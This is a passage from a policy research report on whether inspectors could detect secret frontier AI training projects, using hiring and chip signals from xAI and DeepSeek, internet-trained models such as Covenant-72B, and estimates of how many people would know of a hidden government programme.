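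The names were much more revealing. When xAI's website appeared in July, it listed 12 men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or its DeepMind laboratory (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). One was Jimmy Ba, co-author of the paper that introduced the Adam optimiser. Four months later, *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) listed 12 technical staff, several of them identified from their LinkedIn profiles. Eight had worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. Only two were not founders, and the list left out Ba, probably the best-known recruit.

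An inspector would have seen nothing unusual in the size of xAI's staff that year, but would have noticed the company immediately by checking where people from the leading laboratories had gone. The inspector would not have found DeepSeek that way.

By then xAI already had a model. *Announcing Grok* (2023) describes four months of development and mentions the company's "small team size". On the four benchmarks xAI reported, Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch a year earlier, but not GPT-4. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Grok-1 scored 73 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4. xAI also tested the models on a Hungarian school mathematics exam held after it had collected its training data, and marked the answers by hand. Grok-1 got 59 per cent and GPT-4 got 68. These results put Grok-1 at roughly the one-year limit for a near-frontier model, if xAI's choice of tests was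 fair.

It is unclear how many chips Grok-1 needed. TechCrunch understood xAI to be saying that it had trained the model on tens of thousands, perhaps rented from Oracle. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison had mentioned Oracle's contract with xAI that September. But xAI wrote that its *next* models would require tens of thousands, which suggests that Grok-1 had used fewer.

Accounts also differ on when work began in Memphis. Sizzltek wiki's *Colossus (supercomputer)* dates the decision to March 2024, while Fortune (2024) puts it in June. Fortune also quotes Musk's claim that the cluster of 100,000 H100s took 122 days to complete, which would mean a start in early May. If so, xAI had been building for about a month when the Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, announced the project in *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024). The chamber thanked the building's owner, the city, the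 county and the local utility, so people at those four organisations and the chamber itself must have known something before the public did. The Information had already reported on the supercomputer on 26 May, according to The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024).

Grok-3, trained on Colossus, was xAI's first model that many outsiders placed at the frontier. An early version was the first model to reach 1,400 points on LMArena, where GPT-4o had 1,377, according to Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI*. The LessWrong post *Go Grok Yourself* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who tested the model for about two hours, placed it "somewhere around the state of the art territory" and called the team's speed unprecedented. But the post finds that most users rated the model slightly below the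 best. Karpathy thought the team had started about a year earlier, but 19 months had passed since xAI named its founders.

The burst of job advertisements came later. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at x ai?* estimates that xAI posted one new job a month in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 122 in 2025. These commercial estimates use public data and would miss anyone Musk recruited by telephone. Still, someone watching for a burst of advertisements would probably have noticed it only after Grok-1 and Colossus, and perhaps only after Grok-3.

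Many of the later recruits weren't researchers. In September 2025, xAI's largest team had 1,500 data annotators, who label examples for Grok to learn from, before the company laid off at least 500 of them, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Most other laboratories buy this work from contractors, so comparing headcounts overstates the size of xAI's model-building team relative to its rivals'.

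### How long did other entrants take?

| Organisation | First visible hiring | First competitive model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok-3, February 2025 | 19 months |
| Meta's superintelligence group | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months |
| Xiaomi | November 2025, when Luo Fuli joined | MiMo V2.5 Pro, April 2026 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | No burst, launched in spring 2023 | V3, December 2024 | About 19 months |
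| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None by the end of 2025 | Over 18 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | Over 10 months |

The two shortest intervals are weak evidence of how fast a newcomer could move. Meta already had chips, data and hundreds of people who had worked on Llama, so it spent its ten months rebuilding an existing effort. Xiaomi had released a MiMo model before Luo arrived from DeepSeek, and Chinese media had been reporting since December 2024 that the company was trying to hire her. Counting from those reports would more than triple Xiaomi's interval.

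DeepSeek and xAI make a better comparison, since both started almost from nothing in 2023. They took about the same time to get near the frontier, although xAI had recruited veterans of the leading laboratories and DeepSeek had hardly any. xAI's Grok-3 was the stronger model, and took far more computing to train. DeepSeek began with staff on loan from High-Flyer, and most of its researchers' names became public too late to give a warning, when it published papers about finished models.

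Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) shows a conspicuous wave of OpenAI researchers joining Meta in mid-2025. But the list is deliberately conservative, with only 33 moves in 20 months. It covers only moves between five well-known laboratories, so it would not include someone who left OpenAI for a secret project.

Famous recruits can also cause false alarms. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company raised billions of dollars but had released no model by the end of 2025. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, first released a service for fine-tuning other developers' open models. A watch list of names would have flagged both companies as soon as they were founded. Both may yet build frontier models, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a small, rich company that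 publishes nothing is close to a breakthrough or has failed.

More such companies have appeared since. FutureSearch, a forecasting service whose reports appear to be machine-written, describes Discovery Loop, founded by Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all senior figures at Google. It had a single job advertisement, for a "small, in-person team". Reflection AI has grown to roughly 320 employees, but FutureSearch could identify only a few senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among them. An inspector looking for a hiring surge would investigate Reflection first and might miss Discovery Loop.

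FutureSearch also mentions garden leave, a period of six to twelve months in which people who have resigned stay on the payroll but may not join a competitor. This delays the visible start of a new company. It would also help hide a move to a secret project, because a researcher who resigned and then disappeared for most of a year would not seem unusual.

### How often would the alarm be false?

A company can double its headcount for many reasons besides starting a frontier project. The Information found that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Synthesia, which makes video-creation software, went from 139 to 300, slightly faster proportional growth than OpenAI's. A rule that flagged OpenAI for its growth rate that year would also have flagged Synthesia.

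Even at a frontier laboratory, most hiring has little to do with training models. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12 per cent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI in March 2026, compared with 31 and 28 per cent for sales and related work. If Anthropic had doubled its research openings and changed nothing else, its total openings would have risen by only 12 per cent.

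Denain and Hutcheson also read the job descriptions, and inferred from 15 of OpenAI's openings that the company was working on a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which should make sudden changes easier to spot, but both companies are already known to work on frontier models.

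Some invented numbers show how much trouble false alarms could cause. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 firms start frontier training in a given year. A surge in hiring shows up at 80 per cent of those five, which is 4 firms, and at 4 per cent of the other 995, which is about 40. The chance that a firm with a surge has a real project is then

4 / (4 + 39.8) ≈ 9 per cent.

Few ordinary firms set off the alarm, but they outnumber frontier projects by so much that most alarms are false. With 10,000 firms and still only five projects, the share of alarms that are real falls to 1 per cent.

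A hiring surge raises the chance that a firm has a project from 0.5 per cent to 9 per cent, an 18-fold increase. An inspectorate could reasonably ask 44 firms a few questions to find four projects, though it couldn't accuse any of the firms on this evidence.

Chip purchases help a great deal in telling the real projects from the other firms. Suppose 90 per cent of the real projects and 5 per cent of the other firms buy or rent several thousand AI chips.

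| What triggers an investigation | Real projects found, of 5 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring surge | 4.0 | 40 | 9 per cent |
| Chips | 4.5 | 50 | 8 per cent |
| Both, if unrelated among ordinary firms | 3.6 | 2 | 64 per cent |
| Both, if a quarter of ordinary firms with a surge also get chips | 3.6 | 10 | 27 per cent |
| Either | 4.9 | 88 | 5 per cent |

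Neither signal is very useful alone, but very few ordinary firms show both. But the 64 per cent figure is too optimistic because it is calculated as if the two signals were unrelated. Many firms that hire quickly are AI companies that need chips for their own products, so the 27 per cent figure may be more accurate. Requiring both signals also misses more of the real projects. An inspectorate that mainly wanted to avoid missing projects would investigate every firm that showed either signal and accept nearly 90 false alarms.

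In the real cases, chips were a better warning than hiring. Before xAI or DeepSeek released a model, the press had reported that Musk and High-Flyer each had about 10,000 chips, and neither company had yet hired large numbers of people. Two successes chosen in hindsight don't prove much, though. High-Flyer also bought its chips while it was known only as a trading firm, so anyone who investigated it then might have accepted that the chips were for trading.

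All these numbers are for a company that isn't trying to hide. If only 20 per cent of real projects showed a hiring surge, the alarm would detect one of the five and produce the same 40 false alarms, so about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

### What a government could do differently

A company that wants experienced researchers normally has to persuade them to leave another employer. A government can move people who already work for it, or tell a company to assign staff to a secret project. In either case, nobody has to advertise a job, resign or update a profile. Private owners can do some of this on a smaller scale. Metz and McBride note that Musk has often borrowed engineers from one of his companies to help another, and that Tesla engineers "volunteered" at Twitter after he bought it.

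Reassigned staff leave gaps at their old organisations. If a government wanted 150 people, about the number of researchers and engineers on DeepSeek-V3, it could take ten from each of 15 organisations. Names drop off author lists so often that the loss of ten would hardly stand out. But these 150 people would never have worked together as a team. Taking over an existing team would avoid that problem, but its laboratory would suddenly stop releasing models, which would be easier to notice.

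A government could also classify the paperwork for a military project. Musk's company, by contrast, appeared in a public register within weeks, and the Memphis site needed approval from a local development board and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company.

Money may be harder to hide, and Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could use financial records to detect chip rentals or hiring. He lists this as a way to monitor organisations and people already considered high-risk, and treats finding unknown projects as a separate task. Investigators who know whose accounts to examine might notice a new employer paying several well-known researchers, or a very large signing bonus. Without a name to start from, they would have to find ordinary salaries among millions of others.

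Payments for rented chips should be easier to find than salaries. A payroll of $15 million a year for 150 people would go to 150 bank accounts. Renting the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would cost about $36 million a year at $2 an hour each, and the money might all go to one supplier. Financial intelligence is therefore most promising against a private group that rents its chips, especially from a foreign company. A government that already owned enough chips and kept its researchers on their old salaries would have no new rent or wages to pay.

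## How far from the frontier are models trained over the internet by small collectives?

Models that small groups have trained from scratch over the internet are years behind the frontier. One of the largest, Covenant-72B, came out in March 2026. Its training used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok-3's, and on a common test it scored well below GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The groups have largely overcome slow connections, but they have far too few chips. Their projects can involve many more outsiders than a lean lab with a single cluster, though those outsiders are useful witnesses only if they know what they are helping to train.

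### Why ordinary training needs chips in one place

In ordinary training, each chip processes a different piece of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips combine their results before starting the next step. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

DeepSeek's chips could send data to another server at about 40 gigabytes a second, some 5,000 times faster than a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at the home speed, one training step for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

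Large companies may also spread training over several sites, because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet. An inspector would easily find a dozen data centres of that size, but could miss a few chips in each of a hundred ordinary buildings.

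### How DiLoCo works

Most of the internet-trained models rely on a method from Google DeepMind or on variants of it. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for a long time before it contacts the others:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, usually 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these changes.
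4. A second training rule, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three sites move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The average change is −0.06, so the simplest outer optimiser would set the weight to 0.94. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also adds part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves faster.

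The main experiment shows how much traffic this saves. It had eight sites, a model with 150 million parameters, and 64,000 steps. At 4 bytes per parameter, a site sends 0.6 gigabytes each time it shares its changes:

- after every step: 64,000 × 0.6 = 38,400 gigabytes
- after every 500 steps: 128 × 0.6 ≈ 77 gigabytes.

That is 500 times less, which would cut the upload time on the home connection above from 59 days to under three hours.

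Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo scored 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training on the same amount of text. But a model trained for eight times as many sequential steps, with the same total computing, reached 14.72. Compared with that longer run, DiLoCo saves time and traffic but uses computing less efficiently.

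Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI, using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing. If the pattern continued to 10,000 sites, they would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to get the same result.

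### Sending even less

Douillard and colleagues tested models of up to 400 million parameters. Larger models need further cuts in communication, because the amount of data in each exchange grows with the model. Clark's *Import AI 398* summarises three changes that DeepMind made in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). Sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while they do so, and send each number in 4 bits instead of 32. Together, these changes let sites train over connections about 100 times slower than ordinary training needs. DeepMind trained models of up to 4 billion parameters this way and only simulated larger ones.

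Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a more extreme method called SparseLoCo. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. Compared with sending everything in 32 bits, the saving is

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

Each site kept the changes it didn't send and added most of them to the next round's changes, so a small change that persisted was eventually sent. Because the sites also exchanged data only every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have in ordinary training.

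Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500. These figures are inconsistent. At those speeds, each site would need more than two minutes to send its data, about 2 gigabytes, and another ten minutes to download the changes from 19 other sites. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes, but then the connections were eight times faster than stated and far faster than most homes have.

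### Participants who disappear or cheat

Unlike a data centre's owner, a collective doesn't control all the machines it trains on, and any of them may drop out at any moment. The DiLoCo training method handles this well. When Douillard and colleagues made each site miss half of its exchanges at random, perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent.

Real runs have been a little harder. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes software that drops a server if it sends no signal for six seconds. A new server had to copy the current model from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and the team paused the other servers while it did. When four of the 12 servers failed at once, the team went back to a saved version of the model.

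Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, approved its contributors beforehand. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join, and paid participants through a blockchain, a public ledger that no single person controls. Open, paid participation attracts people who want the payment without doing the work, so Covenant AI's software tests whether each participant's changes make the model better at predicting text. If the changes help more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the software treats them as copied from somebody else. It also scales each contribution so that nobody can dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted changes in a typical round, and the software used about 17 of the submissions.

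### The runs so far

The table covers models that groups pre-trained over the internet. The FLOP figures come from the usual formula, and a dash marks a figure with no reliable source.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Names on report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s in 14 servers, from 30 contributors over the run | 12 |
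| Consilience 40B, Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | — | — |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at once, each with at least 8 B200s | 9 |

Training INTELLECT-1 took 42 days and used servers in up to eight data centres on three continents. Nous Research trained Consilience on Psyche, its own network for pooling chips. Another company, Pluralis, trained an 8-billion-parameter model differently, by splitting the model itself among the machines. No machine has to hold the whole model, so people with ordinary graphics cards can take part.

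Covenant-72B's participants used servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than most hobbyists could afford, and has slightly more computing power than the 16 H100s in the draft treaty's example. The whole training run used almost half the computing that the treaty would allow.

Prime Intellect's two later models differ from those pre-trained over the internet, because in both cases another company had done the pre-training. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model by Alibaba. Contributors' machines wrote answers to problems, and Prime Intellect's trusted servers used those answers to update the weights. This suits slow connections, because contributors can keep working with a slightly outdated model while the new one downloads. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in the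 run and says that writing the answers took four times as much computing as updating the weights.

INTELLECT-3 was not trained over the internet. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) took a base model from Z.ai and post-trained it for two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips, partly on answers from an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 84.6 per cent for Z.ai's own post-trained version. Like Tülu 3, it shows what a small team, in this case 22 people, can add to somebody else's open weights.

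### How far behind are they?

Grok-3, released a year before Covenant-72B, took almost 1,000 times as much computing to train. The gap between Covenant-72B and the lean labs' models is much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much computing as Covenant-72B, and Arcee's Trinity Large took less than three times as much.

Lidin and colleagues compared their base model with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary clusters. The cluster-trained models were Meta's Llama 2, from July 2023, and K2 Diamond, an open model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

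| Model | Trained | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 Diamond | In one cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

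Covenant-72B did about as well as models trained with similar or larger amounts of computation, which suggests that training over the internet did little harm to its quality. But its developers had newer and better training text than Meta had in 2023, which could hide a real loss. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, whose questions have four possible answers. Rivals of its developer, Nous Research, ran the test on an early version, so the score may not be the fairest measure of what Nous can do. Still, the number of operations used to train a model is clearly a poor guide to its quality.

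After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored 67.4 on MMLU. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 three years earlier, so on this test Covenant-72B was more than three years behind the frontier. INTELLECT-1 was further behind. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capabilities index, where GPT-5 scores 150, and compares it to a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### Is the gap closing?

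Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest internet training runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier runs were growing about five times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in

ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI itself gives five and a half, but it doubts that the faster trend can last that long.

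The more recent runs somewhat support that doubt. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and came 16 months later, so computing grew slightly less than fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would not close. Two runs by different groups can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from the early years, when projects were so small that rapid growth was easy.

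Epoch AI thinks the groups are held back by the number of chips they can gather. It estimated that better compression alone would let a group train a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, and that a model of that size would justify about 64 times the computing. Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, so the estimate of size was about right. But Covenant AI trained it on hardly any more text than was used for INTELLECT-1, so the computing grew only eightfold. Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen their training schedule because they had fewer participants than they needed.

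Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, may also have been slower than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. According to Lidin and colleagues, each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a round of just over 21 minutes. With 17 participants, that works out to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, more than 4,000 times slower than those data centres. Epoch AI may have used the chips' maximum speed instead of the speed they achieved.

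To estimate how large a collective could become, Epoch AI looks at two older networks. Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at its peak. In 100 days that would be enough for

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about what GPT-4 took. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth some $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than six times Grok-3's.

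Folding@home and Bitcoin are both loose comparisons. Folding@home could divide its work into separate jobs, whereas everyone training a model has to stay roughly synchronised. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train a model, so Bitcoin shows only how much people will invest when they expect to be paid. Epoch AI concludes that collectives could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their current size but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. Even so, a run at the lower end of that range could by then be far above the limit in the draft treaty.

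### Do scattered chips mean more witnesses?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says inspectors would need to find large, decentralised collections of chips, among other things, and that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. A scattered project needs more staff than a single cluster, so it should be easier for whistleblowers to expose.

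Spreading training over many sites could make a project much harder to keep secret. A site like one of Covenant-72B's performs about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so 26 of them could do as much computation in that time as DeepSeek-V3's final training run. DiLoCo becomes less efficient as sites are added, which raises the number needed to about 57. (V3 itself is too big to train on a site's eight chips, so the project would have to train a smaller model for longer.) If each person who knows about the project has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a year, a project with nine developers has a 91 per cent chance (0.99⁹) of staying secret for that year. Adding one person at each of the 57 sites lowers the chance to 52 per cent (0.99⁶⁶).

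But this assumes that everyone who supplies chips knows who else is involved and who is in charge. People who deal with each other under online pseudonyms can take part without learning either. Prime Intellect's report, for example, thanks 26 contributors to INTELLECT-1, most of them only by pseudonyms such as "kiteman".

Participants could still find out what they were training. DiLoCo gives every site a complete copy of the model and some of the training text, so a participant could ask the model questions. INTELLECT-2's contributors also downloaded the whole model. A participant in a forbidden project could therefore report it and hand over a working copy of the model as proof, even if they couldn't name any of the organisers.

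An organiser has several ways to keep suppliers ignorant. It can split the model among the machines, as Pluralis does, so that each supplier holds only a fragment that can't answer questions. Some AI chips also have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which can hide a customer's work from the machine's owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses this feature as a possible tool for inspectors, but an organiser could also use it to hide a training run from the people hosting it.

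The simplest way to keep such a training run secret would be to rent eight chips from each of 60 cloud companies under a few different names. Cloud companies rent out servers of that size every day and have no particular reason to ask what a customer is training. Hundreds of their employees would help keep the project running without knowing anything to report. Perhaps few people would know about the project beyond the nine who wrote the software and whoever arranged the rentals.

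Spreading training across many sites therefore increases the number of people who witness the project mainly when it has to build and staff those sites itself, as a government hiding its own chips would. A private group could avoid this by renting instead, but it would need a lot of money and would depend on companies that governments could require to identify their customers.

Today's collectives are also a poor guide to how a secret project would work, because they recruit in public. Prime Intellect showed the progress of INTELLECT-1 on a public website, and anyone can count Covenant-72B's participants on the blockchain. Since Covenant AI accepted anybody with the right hardware, an inspector could have joined and received the model. Its participants also exchanged their changes to the model through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare, which could have cut them off. A group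 that wanted secrecy would have to give up open recruitment, which is the main way these collectives have found their chips.

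## How many people would know about a hidden training programme?

On a rough estimate, 70 to 550 people would know something about a secret government project to match a year-old model, and 30 to 200 of them would have to know its purpose. Matching the current frontier might involve 340 to 1,900 people, and going beyond it 820 to 4,800. The counts of model builders come from real laboratories, but many of the other numbers are assumptions. Author lists are little help in counting data-centre staff and suppliers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doesn't estimate their number.

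### An estimate in layers

Suppose a government wants a model like DeepSeek-V3 and trains it on a single cluster of about 2,000 chips.

| Layer | Low | High | Basis (low; high) | Must know the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core model team | 23 | 150 | K2-V2's core contributors; V3's researchers and engineers | Yes |
| Wider engineering and data staff | 15 | 47 | K2-V2's other contributors; V3's annotation, business and compliance staff | Some |
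| Cluster operators | 10 | 52 | Two people on duty at all hours; everyone credited for High-Flyer's A100 cluster | A few at most |
| Builders and suppliers | 10 | 200 | Assumed, for an existing cluster; assumed, for a new one | No |
| Officials who approve and pay | 5 | 50 | One person at each of the five public bodies involved in xAI's Memphis site; ten at each | Those who approve the project itself |
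| Security staff | 10 | 50 | Two guards on duty at all hours; assumed | A few |
| Total | 73 | 549 | | |

Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about eight full-time staff. Covering for holidays and illness raises that to roughly ten.

The low total is optimistic from the government's point of view. There is no good evidence that a team as small as K2-V2's has matched a year-old frontier model, and the total applies only if the cluster already exists, as High-Flyer's did when DeepSeek started. The high total counts some people twice, because several engineers credited for High-Flyer's cluster also worked on V3.

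The figure of 200 builders and suppliers is the largest in the table and the least certain. It has to cover electricians, cooling engineers, the company that assembled the servers and the people who delivered them. Doubling it would raise the high total by more than a third, but none of the added people would need to know what the cluster was for.

### Who would understand what they saw?

The model builders can't avoid knowing what they are making, because they choose its training data and read its answers. Limiting each of them to one part of the project is also hard. As Luan observed, every specialist's choices affect everyone else's work, so they need to talk to one another. Someone in the government also has to know what the project is and approve it. Counting the whole core team and every official gives the range of about 30 to 200. The high end is probably too high, since an official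 who approves a power connection doesn't need to know what the power is for.

Most of the others would see only part of the project. An annotator who writes model answers to chemistry questions would know that somebody is training an AI system, but perhaps not how large it is or whether the treaty allows it. A technician would see thousands of chips working at full power for weeks. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, measurements such as power use may distinguish AI development from running finished models, but are too coarse to tell forbidden development from permitted development. Electricians and delivery drivers would know only that a building needed a lot of power or received many servers.

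People can work on such a project for years without guessing its purpose. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know they were helping to build a bomb.

Unusual activity can also have an ordinary explanation. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that trading firms invest heavily in data-centre engineering because trades collectively worth billions of dollars can depend on reacting nanoseconds sooner. A technician at High-Flyer in 2022 would have had little reason to think that more than 10,000 AI chips were for anything except trading.

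Whether these partial witnesses can help an inspector depends on whether they know what their employer has claimed. A technician who knows that chips are running at full power has nothing to report until he learns that his employer has declared them idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims. Many of the operators in the table could then recognise a violation without knowing anything about the model.

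### How the goal changes the total

The number of people who would know depends heavily on what the government is trying to build.

| | Match a year-old model | Match the current frontier | Go beyond the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data staff | 38–197 | 197–470 | 470–1,254 |
| Everyone else | 35–350 | 140–1,400 | 350–3,500 |
| Total | 70–550 | 340–1,900 | 820–4,800 |

The first row uses the number of people credited on four models: K2-V2 (38), DeepSeek-V3 (197), GPT-5 (470) and Gemini (1,254). The second row assumes that matching the frontier takes four times as many other people as matching a year-old model, and that going beyond it takes ten times as many. Colossus opened with about 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, but the number of guards and officials shouldn't grow nearly as fast.

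The staff figures for the two harder goals may be too high. OpenAI and Google were racing each other and building products at the same time, and a secret project might do neither. DeepSeek credited only 194 people on R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's preview. If Luan is right that fewer than 150 people could conceive and build a frontier model, and a government could recruit them, the low estimate for going beyond the frontier would fall from 820 to about 500.

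But those 150 are the most experienced people in the field, and many of them are well known. A government with ordinary researchers would probably need more than 150, because nobody could tell it in advance which ideas would fail. The difference between matching the frontier and leading it is therefore the main reason the ranges are so far apart. Uncertainty about the number of guards or technicians has much less effect on the estimate of how many people would know the programme's purpose.

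### What the public cases leave out

DeepSeek and the other lean labs recruited openly, and ambitious graduates could see which labs were doing well. DeepSeek's research and engineering team grew from 150 to 270 people in about 16 months. A secret project would lose both advantages and would have to vet every candidate before explaining the job, so it would probably grow more slowly and turn away some capable people.

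A secret team could still read published research, but it couldn't discuss its own problems in public. DeepSeek benefited from public discussion when researchers at another company improved its DualPipe method almost immediately. A secret team would have to find such improvements itself or do without them. If a ban also stopped frontier researchers from publishing, the literature would gradually become less useful too.

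Lean labs also get a lot of labour from companies whose staff never appear on the labs' author lists. Prime Intellect supplied Arcee's cluster, and Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek. A government project would need either outside engineers, who would add to the number of people who could know about it, or more staff of its own, so a lean lab's headcount underestimates how many people the project would involve.

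People at lean labs can leave. Guo Daya could move from DeepSeek to ByteDance, but a member of a secret team who had doubts might have to stay. Making people stay limits the number of former members, but it may also leave the project with unhappy people who know a lot about it.

Secrecy also makes research harder. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. Good records are strong evidence of a hidden programme for anyone who finds them, but if a project keeps poor records, its researchers will waste time repeating failed experiments, and newcomers will take longer to learn what the others know.

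A treaty with technical checks could further increase the number of people who know. Where governments have fitted AI chips with monitoring features, a violator may need specialists to find weaknesses in them or tamper with the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience who said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about any change to an existing chip's design. The company's software requires approvals, several layers of staff sign off, and engineers test the finished chips for anomalies. The paper also argues that a data centre built to avoid detection by satellite would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than an ordinary one.

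A secret project would need fewer staff because it has no customers to support and no app to maintain, but the layered estimate already leaves out most of those jobs. DeepSeek's 150 researchers and engineers are therefore a reasonable guide to how many people would build the model, but a poor one to how many would know about the project.

### How many chips a hidden project might hold

A government might have far more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. That possibility matters a great deal in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The two governments put almost all AI chips in monitored data centres, but some may remain outside them.

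A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on questions for further research, quotes the group's estimate of how much computing power China could gain by diverting chips. If China did so competently for a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The commenter gives the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. According to a reply, the median doesn't yet account for detection.

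In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even the low end is twice as many chips as Colossus had when it opened, and about 100 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

These estimates count chips, so they are only indirect evidence about people. If the median stock were all H100s, it would need about 2 gigawatts with its servers and cooling, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power for the same computation, but a stock of this size would still need many more technicians and electricians than a cluster like V3's. A project that used it only to match a year-old model would have a small core team and a very large supporting staff.

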